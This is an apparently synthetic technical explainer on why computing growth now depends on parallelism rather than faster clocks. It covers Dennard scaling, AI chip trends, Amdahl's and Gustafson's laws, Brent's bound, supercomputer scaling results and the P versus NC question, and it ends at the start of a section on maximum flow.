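# Limits on hardware-driven computing progress: parallel, quantum and optical computing

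## Why faster computing now comes from more processors

A computer's speed depends on how quickly it completes each step and how many steps it carries out at once. For about three decades from the early 1970s, both improved together because manufacturers kept shrinking the transistor, the electrical switch used to build processors, and smaller transistors switch faster. In the mid-2000s, the time per step nearly stopped improving. Computing power has kept growing since then mainly because engineers put more arithmetic units on each chip and more chips in each building. Researchers and companies now pursue three routes to further growth: still more processors working at once, quantum computers, which calculate with quantum states in place of ordinary bits, and optical processors, which do part of a calculation with light.

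### Dennard scaling and its end

At each tick of a processor's clock, its circuits finish one small stage of work. The clock rate, measured in gigahertz (billions of ticks per second), determines how quickly they complete these stages. In the early 1970s, Robert Dennard of IBM devised a method for raising the clock rate without overheating the chip. Borkar and Chien (2011) give the numbers in *The Future of Microprocessors*. Every generation, or about two years, manufacturers cut each dimension of the transistor by 30%. This halves its area, so twice as many fit on the same chip. The transistor also switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Manufacturers also lower the supply voltage by 30%, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor constant.

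A switching circuit draws power P = CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt), V the voltage and f the frequency. Under Dennard scaling, each new generation of smaller transistors cuts capacitance and voltage to 0.7 of their old values and raises frequency to 1.4 times its old value. Power per transistor therefore falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, so twice as many transistors can fit in the same area without giving off more heat. Borkar and Chien, who draw mostly on Intel's data, attribute almost a hundredfold of the thousandfold gain in microprocessor performance over the twenty years before their paper to transistor speed alone.

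Leakage ended it. A transistor starts to conduct when the voltage on it passes a threshold, and a lower supply voltage calls for a lower threshold. But no transistor switches off completely, and the current that leaks through it grows exponentially as the threshold falls, roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt. Once leakage made up a substantial part of a chip's power, designers could not lower the threshold any further, and the supply voltage stuck at around one volt. The same formula then gives a very different result for each new generation:

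| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed, clock still rising | Voltage and clock both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7× | 0.7× | 0.7× |
| Voltage | 0.7× | 1× | 1× |
| Clock rate | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1× |
| Power per unit of area | about 1× | about 2× | 1.4× |

Clock speeds had to stop rising because a chip whose heat output doubles every two years would soon melt. Energy efficiency kept improving, but more slowly. *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, a set of teaching notes from Gustavus Adolphus College, puts the earlier gain at 2.8 times as many switching events per unit of energy each generation, and the later gain at 2 times. A conference speaker quoted by insideHPC described a larger slowdown, with the gain in performance per watt falling from 2.8 times to about 1.3. Shrinking capacitance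 at fixed voltage gives a gain of 1.4 times, between the two later estimates.

### What kept growing

Moore's law survived this, though people often confuse it with what ended. The law, named after Gordon Moore of Intel, concerns the number of transistors on a chip, not how long one step takes. In 1975 Moore projected that this number would double every two years. Jani (2021), in *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years*, counts 2,300 transistors in the Intel 4004 of 1971 and 54 billion in the largest chip surveyed. That is between 24 and 25 doublings in fifty years, almost exactly Moore's rate, although part of the increase comes from larger chips. Microsoft's Maia 200, an AI chip from January 2026, has more than 140 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

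Clock rates have not grown this way. Intel sold a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004, and twenty years later its fastest desktop chips reached about 6 GHz in short bursts. If clock rates had kept rising by a factor of 1.4 every two years, they would have passed 100 GHz by then. The date of the plateau depends on which machines one counts. The Shape of Code, a blog on software measurement, puts it around 2010.

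Single-processor speed has grown somewhat faster than clock speed because designers found ways to complete more work per tick. It is usually measured by single-thread performance, the speed of a program that runs as one sequence of instructions. Rupp, who maintains a widely copied dataset of processor trends, found that this was still rising slightly in the mid-2010s. In a later update, *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, Rupp attributed the recent gains primarily to compilers, the programs that translate source code for the machine, which could now find parallel work in supposedly sequential benchmarks. Part of even this modest rise therefore came from parallelism. Single-thread performance still matters to ordinary users. Nintil's *Progress in semiconductors, or Moore's law is not dead yet* gives the example of a web browser whose JavaScript engine runs on a single thread, so more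 cores (complete processors on one chip) do not make its pages load instantly.

Designers used the extra transistors for more cores instead of one enormous core because, as Borkar and Chien explain, a core's performance grows only as the square root of its transistor count. This relationship, called Pollack's rule, was observed over several generations of Intel chips. Their example is a chip with 150 million transistors for logic, at a time when a good core took 25 million. One giant core using all 150 million would be √6, or about 2.5, times as fast as a standard core. Six standard cores would have six times the throughput of one. Thirty small cores of 5 million transistors each would run at only 0.45 of the standard speed, but their combined throughput would be 13 times that of a standard core. That is about five times the giant core's throughput, provided that the program can keep all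 thirty busy. A program with no parallelism would run slowest on the small cores.

Supercomputers have also added processors, on a larger scale. In *Supercomputer trend data*, Hatfield (2019) found that the number of cores in the world's top-ranked machine rose from 140 to 10.6 million in 21 years.

### Operations, delays and data rates

The size of a numerical computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, such as additions or multiplications. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that training Grok 4, a language model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak. At that speed, one H100 would need about 16,000 years to train Grok 4,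 and 200,000 of them would need about a month. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of peak speed.

Latency and bandwidth describe the movement of data, which a count of operations leaves out. Latency is the delay before a result or message arrives, however much data is sent. Bandwidth is the amount of data that can be moved per second. A lorry full of hard disks has very high bandwidth but also very high latency. Engineers can usually increase bandwidth by laying more wires side by side, but this doesn't reduce latency. Latency also has a physical minimum because signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 10 centimetres in one tick of a 3 GHz clock.

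Bandwidth has improved far more than latency, much as transistor counts kept rising after clock rates levelled off. The Shape of Code reports that one PC bought for 2024 had 3.5 times the memory bandwidth of the average PC in 2009, which had 100 times that of 1991. But according to Borkar and Chien, the wait for one item from main memory grew from tens of clock ticks to hundreds, and levelled off only because clock rates did. Networks have a similar problem. The switches that route messages between computers are themselves processors, as the course notes *Dennard scaling* point out, so their latency stopped improving when processors stopped getting faster.

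Moving data also takes energy. Borkar and Chien calculated how much for a processor that performs 3 trillion operations a second, which must bring 576 trillion bits a second to its arithmetic units. If each bit travels one millimetre, at 0.1 picojoules per bit, moving the data uses 58 watts of the 65 they budgeted for a whole desktop chip.

### Why matrix multiplication suits parallel chips

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply matrix A by matrix B, one takes each row of A with each column of B, multiplies the paired entries and adds up the products:

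c_ij = a_i1·b_1j + a_i2·b_2j + … + a_in·b_nj

Multiplying two grids of n rows and n columns this way produces n² results. Each result takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, so the whole product takes about 2n³ FLOP.

Nearly all the arithmetic in modern AI has this form. In a typical layer of a neural network, every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights form one matrix, and the inputs form another because the machine processes many words or images at once, each as a row. Training works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, which also consists of matrix products.

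Matrix multiplication is close to ideal for a parallel machine because no entry in the product depends on any other. For n = 10,000, the product has 100 million entries and requires 2 trillion FLOP. With enough arithmetic units, all the multiplications could happen at once, and adding the products in pairs, then the sums in pairs, would take 14 more rounds, for a total of 15 consecutive steps. The operation also places only modest demands on memory, since each number, once fetched, is used in 10,000 multiplications. And because every unit does the same thing at the same time, the chip can use its transistors for arithmetic and very few for control. Borkar and Chien cite cases in which circuits hardwired for one kind of calculation use 50 to 500 times less energy than a general-purpose design.

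AI chips follow from this shift to more processors. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists dedicated matrix multiplication units among its criteria for deciding whether an unfamiliar processor is an AI chip. Such chips do not need a fast clock. The H100 runs at just under 2 GHz, about half the rate of the 2004 Pentium.

### How fast AI computing grows, and from what

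Epoch AI measures the supply of AI computing in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* explains that a chip's value in this unit is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of the H100, so the unit reflects specifications and not what a program achieves. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing, measured this way, tripled in 2025, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. There are hints of further slowing, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The computing that goes into frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since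 2020, faster than the supply of chips.

Pilz and colleagues found that better chips and more chips contributed equally to the growth in performance of the leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025. Total performance grew 2.5 times a year, while the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6 times a year. The record holder in 2019 had 27,648 chips, and the record holder in March 2025 had 200,000.

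By other measures, more of the growth comes from buying more hardware. Epoch AI split the growth of training runs since 2018 into faster chips (1.41 times a year), more chips (1.69 times) and longer runs (1.53 times). On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, better chips account for only about 27% of the growth. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now holds the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The record for electrical power at a single site doubles only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Together, these rates imply that computing per watt improves about 1.4 times a year, which agrees with the 40% that Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives for leading chips. About 30% of the growth in the largest sites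 therefore comes from efficiency, and the rest from installing more hardware.

In Epoch AI's sales data, spending on chips grew much faster than the performance each dollar bought. A dollar bought 2.5 times as much peak performance at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2023. Over the same period, quarterly spending on the chips in the dataset rose sixteenfold, from under $4 billion to $60 billion.

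Even among the gains from better chips, only a small part comes from faster clocks. Between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022, the price rose sixfold and computation per dollar rose seventeenfold, so the newer chip is about 100 times as powerful. Clock speed rose by only a third, from about 1.5 to 2 GHz according to Nvidia's specifications. Nearly all of the remaining 75-fold improvement came from more and denser arithmetic units and from using fewer bits per number. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles throughput, but common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

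Buying more processors also has limits. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time, because companies that once rented chips must now build data centres and, at larger scales, power stations and then chip factories. The trend at the time implied a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but on this reasoning it would be delayed until about 2035. Sales figures have not clearly shown this slowdown so far. Developers can also use more computing by training models for longer, but this approach is closer to its limit. Epoch AI calculates that training runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a run started later on better hardware would overtake them, and that frontier models will reach that length around 2027.

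Adding processors also speeds up only the parts of a task that can be split among them, so the remaining parts limit the total speedup, a rule known as Amdahl's law. Quantum computers might solve certain problems in far fewer steps. Optical hardware might compute matrix products, or carry data between chips, using less energy than electronics. How much can each of these three approaches add if single processors stay about as fast as they are now?

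## How the unsplittable part of a task caps parallel speedup

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a program takes an hour on one processor and spends 5% of that hour, or three minutes, on steps that must run one at a time, such as reading its input. Extra processors can shorten the other 57 minutes but not those three. Even with unlimited processors, the program takes at least three minutes, so it can never run more than 20 times as fast.

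For the general formula, set the time on one processor to 1, and let s be the serial fraction, the share of that time spent on steps that must run one at a time. If N processors divide the rest perfectly, the serial steps still take s and the rest takes (1 − s)/N. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With s = 5% and N = 1,024, the task takes 0.05 + 0.95/1,024, or about 0.0509, of its original time, a speedup of about 19.6. As N grows, the speedup approaches 1/s, which is 20. Nineteen processors give a speedup of 10, and adding the other 1,005 does not quite double it.

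Some real programs come close to this example. *Inside madupite* (2025) fits the formula to measured run times of madupite, a program that plans sequences of decisions under uncertainty, and estimates that about 95% of its code runs in parallel. That gives a maximum speedup of about 20 times.

Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, made the original argument without writing down the formula. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in production programs did "data management housekeeping", which appeared to be sequential, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. A machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, so Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times the sequential rate. Later measurements found far smaller serial fractions in many scientific programs, but the formula holds for any value of s.

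The same reasoning applies when hardware speeds up only part of a program, whether or not it does so by adding processors. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives the general formula. If the parts of a program take shares w₁, w₂, … of the original time and become a₁, a₂, … times as fast, the total speedup is 1/(w₁/a₁ + w₂/a₂ + …). The parts that speed up least soon limit the total speedup. In *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems*, DeWitt, Gardner and colleagues (2026) moved a simulation of metal alloys from ordinary processor cores to graphics processors (GPUs), the highly parallel chips that also run most AI. On the Summit supercomputer, the two main kinds of calculation became 9.6 and 17.6 times as fast. The remaining operations became only 1.8 times as fast, so their share of the main loop's time rose from 6% to 35%. The whole program ran 9.3 times as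 fast.

### Gustafson's reply

John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories objected in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) that people rarely buy a bigger machine to run the same problem. He argued that users with more processors enlarge the problem, for instance by using a finer grid, until a run takes as long as they are willing to wait. The serial part, such as loading the program, takes about the same time as before, while the amount of parallel work grows with the number of processors.

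Now let s be the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, and set that time to 1. A single processor doing the same enlarged job would need s for the serial part and (1 − s)N for the rest, so

scaled speedup = s + (1 − s)N = N − s(N − 1)

With s = 5% and N = 1,024, this gives a speedup of about 973. Gustafson reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 for three engineering programs on a 1,024-processor machine. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a NASA report, newspaper stories suggested that the Sandia team had disproved Amdahl's law.

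Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws are consistent, but "5% serial" describes a different program in each. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Amdahl's 5% is a share of the running time on one processor, while Gustafson's is a share of the running time on all 1,024. If one processor ran Gustafson's program, the serial steps would take 0.05 of 973 time units, or about 0.005%. With that serial share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 973. Conversely, when Amdahl's program runs on 1,024 processors, its serial steps take 98.2% of the time, and with that share Gustafson's formula gives 19.6, as Amdahl's does. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) shows the same equivalence by writing Gustafson's law in Amdahl's form, with a parallel share that grows with the number of processors.

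Gustafson mixes the two measures in his argument. He gives the serial fractions of the three programs as 0.4% to 0.8%, which in Amdahl's formula would limit their speedups to roughly 110 to 200. But these percentages fit as shares of the time on the parallel machine, where a serial fraction of 0.4% gives a speedup of 1,024 − 0.004 × 1,023, or about 1,020. Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988), in *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, put the equivalent serial share of the enlarged problems at only 3 to 10 parts per million.

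Which formula matters depends on what the user wants. Engineers speak of strong scaling when they add processors to a problem of fixed size, and of weak scaling when the problem grows in proportion to the number of processors. A forecaster who wants the same forecast sooner needs strong scaling. One who wants a more detailed forecast in the same time needs weak scaling. Gustafson and colleagues measured both with a program that simulates waves striking an obstacle:

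| Processors | Speedup, fixed problem | Speedup, problem grows with processors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| 16 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 64 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| 256 | 226 | 255 |
| 1,024 | 637 | 1,020 |

The fixed-size problem took 12,780 seconds on one processor and 20 seconds on 1,024. Dividing the work perfectly would have cut the time to 12.5 seconds. More than half of the extra time came from inefficiency within each processor. Each one held only 6 by 6 grid points, so it spent much of its time starting loops that ended almost immediately.

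The figure of 1,020 does not account for the extra timesteps that a finer grid needs. The largest grid was 32 times finer in each direction than the smallest, so it required shorter timesteps. The team kept the number of timesteps constant, so the large run covered only 1/32 of the small run's simulated time. Following the wave for the same length of time would take 32 times as many steps, and each step can start only after the previous one finishes. The run would then last nearly five days instead of three and a half hours, even with all 1,024 processors.

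### Work, span and Brent's bound

Amdahl's formula divides a program into a serial part and a part that any number of processors can share. In most programs, though, some stages can use three processors and others can use thousands. Computer scientists therefore use two other quantities, work and span. Work is the total number of operations. Span is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before, which sets the shortest possible running time with unlimited processors. *Why "Deep" Often Means "Slow"* compares this limit to prerequisites in a university degree. A student can take many courses at once, but cannot graduate in fewer terms than the longest chain of prerequisites requires.

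If each operation takes one step, N processors need at least work/N steps, and they also need at least as many steps as the span. The speedup therefore cannot exceed work/span, a ratio that Westrick (2025), in *The Work-Span Cost Model*, calls the parallelism of the computation. Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved that a good schedule comes close to these limits:

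time ≤ work/N + span

The textbook chapter *Parallel Algorithms* proves that a schedule takes at most twice the best possible time if no processor is ever idle while an operation is ready to run. In some steps all N processors are busy, and there can be at most work/N of these steps. In every other step there are fewer ready operations than processors, so every ready operation runs and the longest remaining chain gets one operation shorter. The number of these steps is at most the span. Neither work/N nor the span can exceed the best possible time, so their sum is at most twice that time.

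Adding 1,048,576 numbers in pairs, as in the matrix products described earlier, takes 1,048,575 additions (the work) in 20 rounds (the span). With 1,024 processors, Brent's bound gives at most 1,044 steps, a speedup of at least 1,004. With 524,288 processors, the sum takes 20 steps. If each of 1,048,575 operations instead needs the result of the one before, the span equals the work, and the chain takes 1,048,575 steps on any number of processors.

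Sometimes a long chain of dependent steps comes only from how the program is written. A loop that adds a million numbers to a running total, one at a time, has a span of about a million. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, cuts the span to 20. Madden (2010), in *Parallel Computing*, says that no parallel machine can usefully speed up calculating the Fibonacci sequence, in which every number is the sum of the two before it, without a fundamentally different algorithm. Such an algorithm exists, because each step amounts to multiplying by the same two-by-two matrix, and a computer can group matrix products in pairs just as it groups sums. For some other problems, nobody has found a way to shorten the chain.

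Brent's bound also has a tighter form, span + (work − span)/N. Dividing the work by this time gives Amdahl's formula, with s equal to span/work. For the sum in pairs, s is about 0.002%. The serial fraction therefore need not be a separate block of code. With this s, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup that a program is guaranteed to reach if communication takes no time.

A change that reduces the work can lengthen the span. *Parallel Algorithms* describes, with simplified figures, a chess program whose developers tested it on 32 processors but planned to run it on 512. One optimisation cut the time on 32 processors from 65 seconds to 40. It halved the work from 2,048 processor-seconds to 1,024 but raised the span from 1 second to 8. By the bound, the old version would take 5 seconds on 512 processors and the new one 10, so the developers dropped the optimisation. The two versions would be equally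 fast on about 146 processors.

The opposite mistake is to gain parallelism by doing far more work, and Madden found several published examples. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network, is easy to run in parallel, but it takes on the order of n² steps on a sparse network with n junctions. Dijkstra's algorithm, which solves the same problem but is harder to divide, takes about n log n. For a million junctions, ignoring constant factors, Bellman–Ford would need about 50,000 processors to match Dijkstra's algorithm running on one. Madden thought such limits explained why most software outside supercomputing, large servers and graphics had remained serial. Much of the growth in computing since has come from those exceptions, including AI, which runs largely on chips descended from graphics processors.

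### Communication and coordination

Brent explicitly ignored the time that processors spend fetching data and exchanging results. In practice this time often grows with the number of processors, and beyond some point the increase outweighs the gain from dividing the work further. Suppose each processor adds a hundred-thousandth of the original run time in coordination. The time on N processors becomes s + (1 − s)/N + 0.00001N, where s is the unsplittable share of the original run time. With s = 5%, the speedup peaks at about 17.8 with 308 processors. It falls to 16.3 with 1,024 and to 6.7 with 10,000.

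Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing one memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of a single processor, because of the switches connecting them to the memory. They would run only 1.8 times as fast, because they would sometimes have to wait for each other.

Splitting a problem among more processors increases the share of time each one spends communicating. When a processor simulates a square patch of a grid, its arithmetic grows with the area of the patch, but the data it exchanges with its neighbours grows only with the length of the edges. On the Sandia machine, a patch of 192 by 192 points needed about 3 seconds of arithmetic per timestep and less than 4 milliseconds of communication. Gustafson and colleagues estimated that a processor with only 50 variables would calculate for 6 milliseconds and exchange data for 4. Most of those 4 milliseconds would be latency, because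 each message took 0.35 milliseconds to start, as long as dozens of arithmetic operations.

Good programming can reduce these overheads. The Sandia team needed 61 seconds to send a program to 512 processors one after another. When each processor that had received the program helped pass it on, it took 1.3 seconds, because the number of rounds grew only with the logarithm of the number of processors. Designers of groups of AI chips use similar methods, since those chips also have to exchange results.

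### Scaling on current supercomputers

DeWitt and colleagues measured both kinds of scaling on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with tens of thousands of GPUs. Their program simulates how small particles grow inside a nickel alloy during heat treatment. They ran it on grids of three sizes, starting each time with 8, 64 or 512 GPUs and then repeatedly doubling the number:

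| GPUs used | 191 million grid points | 1.5 billion grid points | 12.2 billion grid points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting number (8, 64 or 512) | 568 s | 1,077 s | 1,379 s |
| 2 times as many | 326 s | 643 s | 793 s |
| 4 times as many | 206 s | 322 s | 381 s |
| 8 times as many | 133 s | 168 s | 228 s |
| Number at which the run slows down | 1,024 GPUs | 2,048 GPUs | 8,192 GPUs |

Each column shows strong scaling. Eight times as many GPUs made the runs 4.3 to 6.4 times as fast, but doubling the number further eventually made every run slower. Each row shows weak scaling, with the same number of grid points per GPU throughout. Perfect weak scaling would keep the time constant, but in the first row it rises 2.4-fold. The program relies on Fourier transforms, which combine data from the entire grid, so its GPUs must exchange far more data than the edges of their patches. The extra time a larger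 transform should take in theory explains only part of the increase. DeWitt and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from a shortage of registers, the fastest storage inside each GPU. Even so, 1,024 GPUs simulated a seven-hour heat treatment in five and a half hours. The team estimates that the same simulation would have taken 50 to 115 days on 512 ordinary processor cores.

Other programs scale much better. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (2025) reports runs on up to 9,000 of Frontier's nodes, each of which holds eight GPUs. The cosmology program kept 92% of the ideal speedup in strong scaling and 95% in weak scaling. However, the fixed problem used for strong scaling had 113 billion particles, so each node still had more than 12 million to work on at the largest scale. The timings also cover only the main solver, averaged over four timesteps, so they leave out any serial work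 elsewhere in the program.

Large machines can also run many small jobs side by side. In *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025), physicists using El Capitan, a supercomputer with more than 11,000 nodes, found that each part of their calculation ran best on eight nodes. They filled the machine by running many parts at once, which produced more results per day but did not make any single part finish sooner.

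For a simulation that advances through time, the number of steps per second can matter more than the total number of operations. *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025) reports tests of a program that simulates the motion of atoms, on up to 8,192 nodes of Frontier and El Capitan. Given enough nodes, two of the three models tested reached about 1,000 timesteps per second for any number of atoms, and the third never exceeded 100. A typical timestep covers one femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating one microsecond at 1,000 timesteps per second takes about 11.6 days. Adding nodes lets researchers simulate more atoms at that rate but does not shorten the time needed to simulate a microsecond.

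## Problems with no known fast parallel algorithm

### P, NC and P-completeness

Parallel algorithms can shorten the long chain of dependent steps in computing a running total or the Fibonacci sequence to a few dozen steps. For many other problems, researchers have searched for such an algorithm for decades without success. They can compare these problems using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or processors they need, but no one has yet proved that any of them requires a long chain of dependent steps.

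The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². The class NC contains the problems that a parallel machine can solve in time polynomial in the logarithm of n, such as (log n)², using a number of processors polynomial in n. For an input of a million items, n² is a trillion, while (log₂ n)² is about 400. According to *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026), the usual variants of the parallel machine differ only by factors too small to move a problem into or out of NC.

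Sorting is in NC. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) describes a simple method that assigns one processor to every pair of items. The processors compare all the pairs at once, then count how many items are smaller than each item by adding up the results in pairs, which gives its position in the sorted list. Sorting a million items this way takes about 20 rounds of addition but needs a trillion processors, although better methods need far fewer processors. The definition of NC allows so many because a fixed number of processors could not reduce a polynomial running time to a logarithmic one.

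Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of polynomially many in turn. No one knows whether every problem in P is also in NC. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it by a fast parallel procedure called a reduction. A fast parallel algorithm for one P-complete problem could therefore be used to solve every problem in P quickly, by translating each into that problem first. The reduction has to be fast in parallel, or the translation could take as long as solving the original problem.

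### The circuit value problem

The standard P-complete problem is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a given circuit of logic gates on given inputs. An AND gate outputs true if both its inputs are true, an OR gate outputs true if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A single processor can work through the gates in order, so the problem is in P.

With unlimited processors, the obvious method is to repeatedly evaluate every gate whose inputs are ready, which takes as many rounds as the circuit has layers. To save time, some processors could evaluate the second half of the circuit before the first half is finished, for every combination of values that might reach it. One wire crossing the middle gives two combinations, but 100 wires give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Very narrow circuits therefore have fast parallel algorithms, and so do circuits with very few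 layers, but nobody has found one for circuits in general. Karczmarz and Pilarski (2026) note in *Strongly Polynomial Parallel Maximum Flow Revisited* that no known algorithm for the circuit value problem has a span that grows as slowly as n^0.99.

Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that the circuit value problem is P-complete. His proof uses the fact that computers are built from logic gates. If a program runs for a polynomial number of steps, one can lay out a copy of the machine's circuitry for each step and connect each copy to the next. This produces a single circuit of polynomial size whose output is the program's answer. A fast parallel algorithm for evaluating circuits would therefore speed up every polynomial-time program. Greenlaw and colleagues say that such an algorithm for a closely related problem would amount to an interpreter that runs arbitrary programs in a highly parallel way.

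Most researchers doubt that such an interpreter can exist, and they often call P-complete problems "inherently sequential". The phrase rests on the unproved belief that P and NC differ, and Greenlaw and colleagues say they know of no problem that is provably inherently sequential. The evidence is mostly that attempts to find fast parallel algorithms for these problems have failed. Their book lists about 140 P-complete problems, or closer to 500 with variants, and a fast parallel algorithm for any one would provide one for all the others. The best general method they report for making circuits shallower reduces T steps only to about T/log T. For a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that is a 20-fold gain, and it needs something like 2^50,000 gates. Compilers that tried to parallelise ordinary programs automatically in the 1990s usually made them no more than 5 to 10 times as fast.

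Whether P equals NC was still an open question in August 2026, when Karczmarz and Pilarski described what would be needed to prove that it does. However, a long record of failed attempts to disprove a conjecture does not guarantee that it is true. In October 2026, an OpenAI model produced a machine-checked proof refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

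### Bipartite matching moves into NC

Some problems that seemed to require sequential steps have turned out to be solvable in parallel. One example is bipartite matching. Suppose a firm has n workers, n jobs and a list of the jobs each worker can do. The problem is to determine whether every worker can be given a different job from their list and, if so, which job each should get.

Textbook algorithms assign workers to jobs one at a time. If all the jobs a new worker can do are taken, the algorithm looks for a chain of moves in which, for example, the new worker takes Ann's job, Ann takes Bob's, and Bob takes one that is free. Each chain depends on all the assignments made so far, so the algorithm has to find the chains one after another. *Bipartite Matching is in NC* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best parallel algorithm of this kind takes time proportional to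 n^(2/3), which is far more than any power of log n for large n.

A different approach uses the determinant, a number calculated from a square table. Here the table has a row for each worker and a column for each job on the firm's list, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere. The determinant is a sum with one term for every way of picking one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column. Each term is the product of the entries picked, with a plus or minus sign. A term is nonzero only if every entry picked is 1, so each nonzero term corresponds to a perfect matching, in which every worker gets a different job that he or she can do.

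If no perfect matching exists, the determinant is therefore zero. But it can also be zero when perfect matchings exist, because their terms may cancel. For two workers who can each do both jobs, it is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, although there are two perfect matchings.

In 1979 László Lovász avoided this problem by replacing each 1 with a random number. If the four entries in the small example become 3, 7, 5 and 2, the determinant is 3 × 2 − 7 × 5 = −29, and the two matchings no longer cancel. With numbers drawn from 1 to 100n, the chance of an accidental zero is at most 1%, and repeating the test makes it as small as needed. The determinant has n! terms, but fast parallel methods can calculate it without listing them. Limaye and Husfeldt (2026), in *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC*, call the existence of such methods far from obvious.

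This test shows only whether a matching exists. If processors searched for one separately, they might return pieces of different matchings that do not fit together. Two groups solved this in the 1980s, again with random numbers. One group, Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani, gave each possible pairing a random weight. With good probability, exactly one perfect matching then has the smallest total weight, so all the processors look for the same one.

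In 2016, Fenner, Gurjar and Thierauf came close to a fast parallel algorithm that doesn't use random numbers, but theirs needed a number of processors that grows like n^(log n), or about 10³⁰ for 1,000 workers. In 2024, *Geometric Bipartite Matching is in NC* still described finding a deterministic NC algorithm as a challenging open question. Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf found one in June 2026.

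Chatterjee and colleagues use fixed blocks of numbers instead of random numbers. They first add n − 1 columns for each worker, with a 1 in that worker's row only. With three workers, the table grows from three columns to nine. They then replace each 1 with a block of 75 rows and 28 columns, and each 0 with a block of zeros, so the final table has 225 rows and 252 columns. The algorithm checks whether the rows are independent, meaning that no row is a combination of the others, because a table that isn't square has no determinant. A parallel machine can also do this check quickly. The team proved that the rows are independent exactly when a perfect matching exists.

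One direction of the proof uses counting. By Philip Hall's theorem, a perfect matching fails to exist only if some group of workers can do fewer jobs than it has members. Suppose the three workers can do only two of the three jobs. Then all the non-zero numbers in their 225 rows lie in the blocks for those two jobs and the six extra columns. That makes 8 × 28 = 224 columns, so the 225 rows cannot all be independent.

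The proof of the other direction uses polynomials. The entries in each block are successive powers of chosen numbers, so if the rows are not independent, the combination that links them defines a set of polynomials that are zero at many prescribed points. These polynomials can share only a limited number of such zeros. The team shows that they can stay within this limit only if some group of workers has too few jobs, which rules out a perfect matching.

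The same paper also gives an NC algorithm for finding a matching, not only for deciding whether one exists. Oded Goldreich notes that the result covers only bipartite graphs, in which every pairing joins members of two separate groups. It does not show that the harder problem of pairing members of a single group is in NC.

The proof that bipartite matching is in NC does not count against the belief that P and NC differ, because nobody had shown the problem to be P-complete. Theorists already expected it to be in NC, since widely believed conjectures imply that efficient randomised algorithms have efficient deterministic counterparts. Aaronson explains in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* that removing randomness from an algorithm has very little direct practical importance, because computers already have excellent sources of random numbers.

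### Maximum flow, on both sides of the boundary

Maximum flow is closely related to bipartite matching. The problem is to find the most that can flow per second from a source to a destination through a network of one-way pipes, each with a given capacity. Whether it is in NC or P-complete depends on how the capacities are written.

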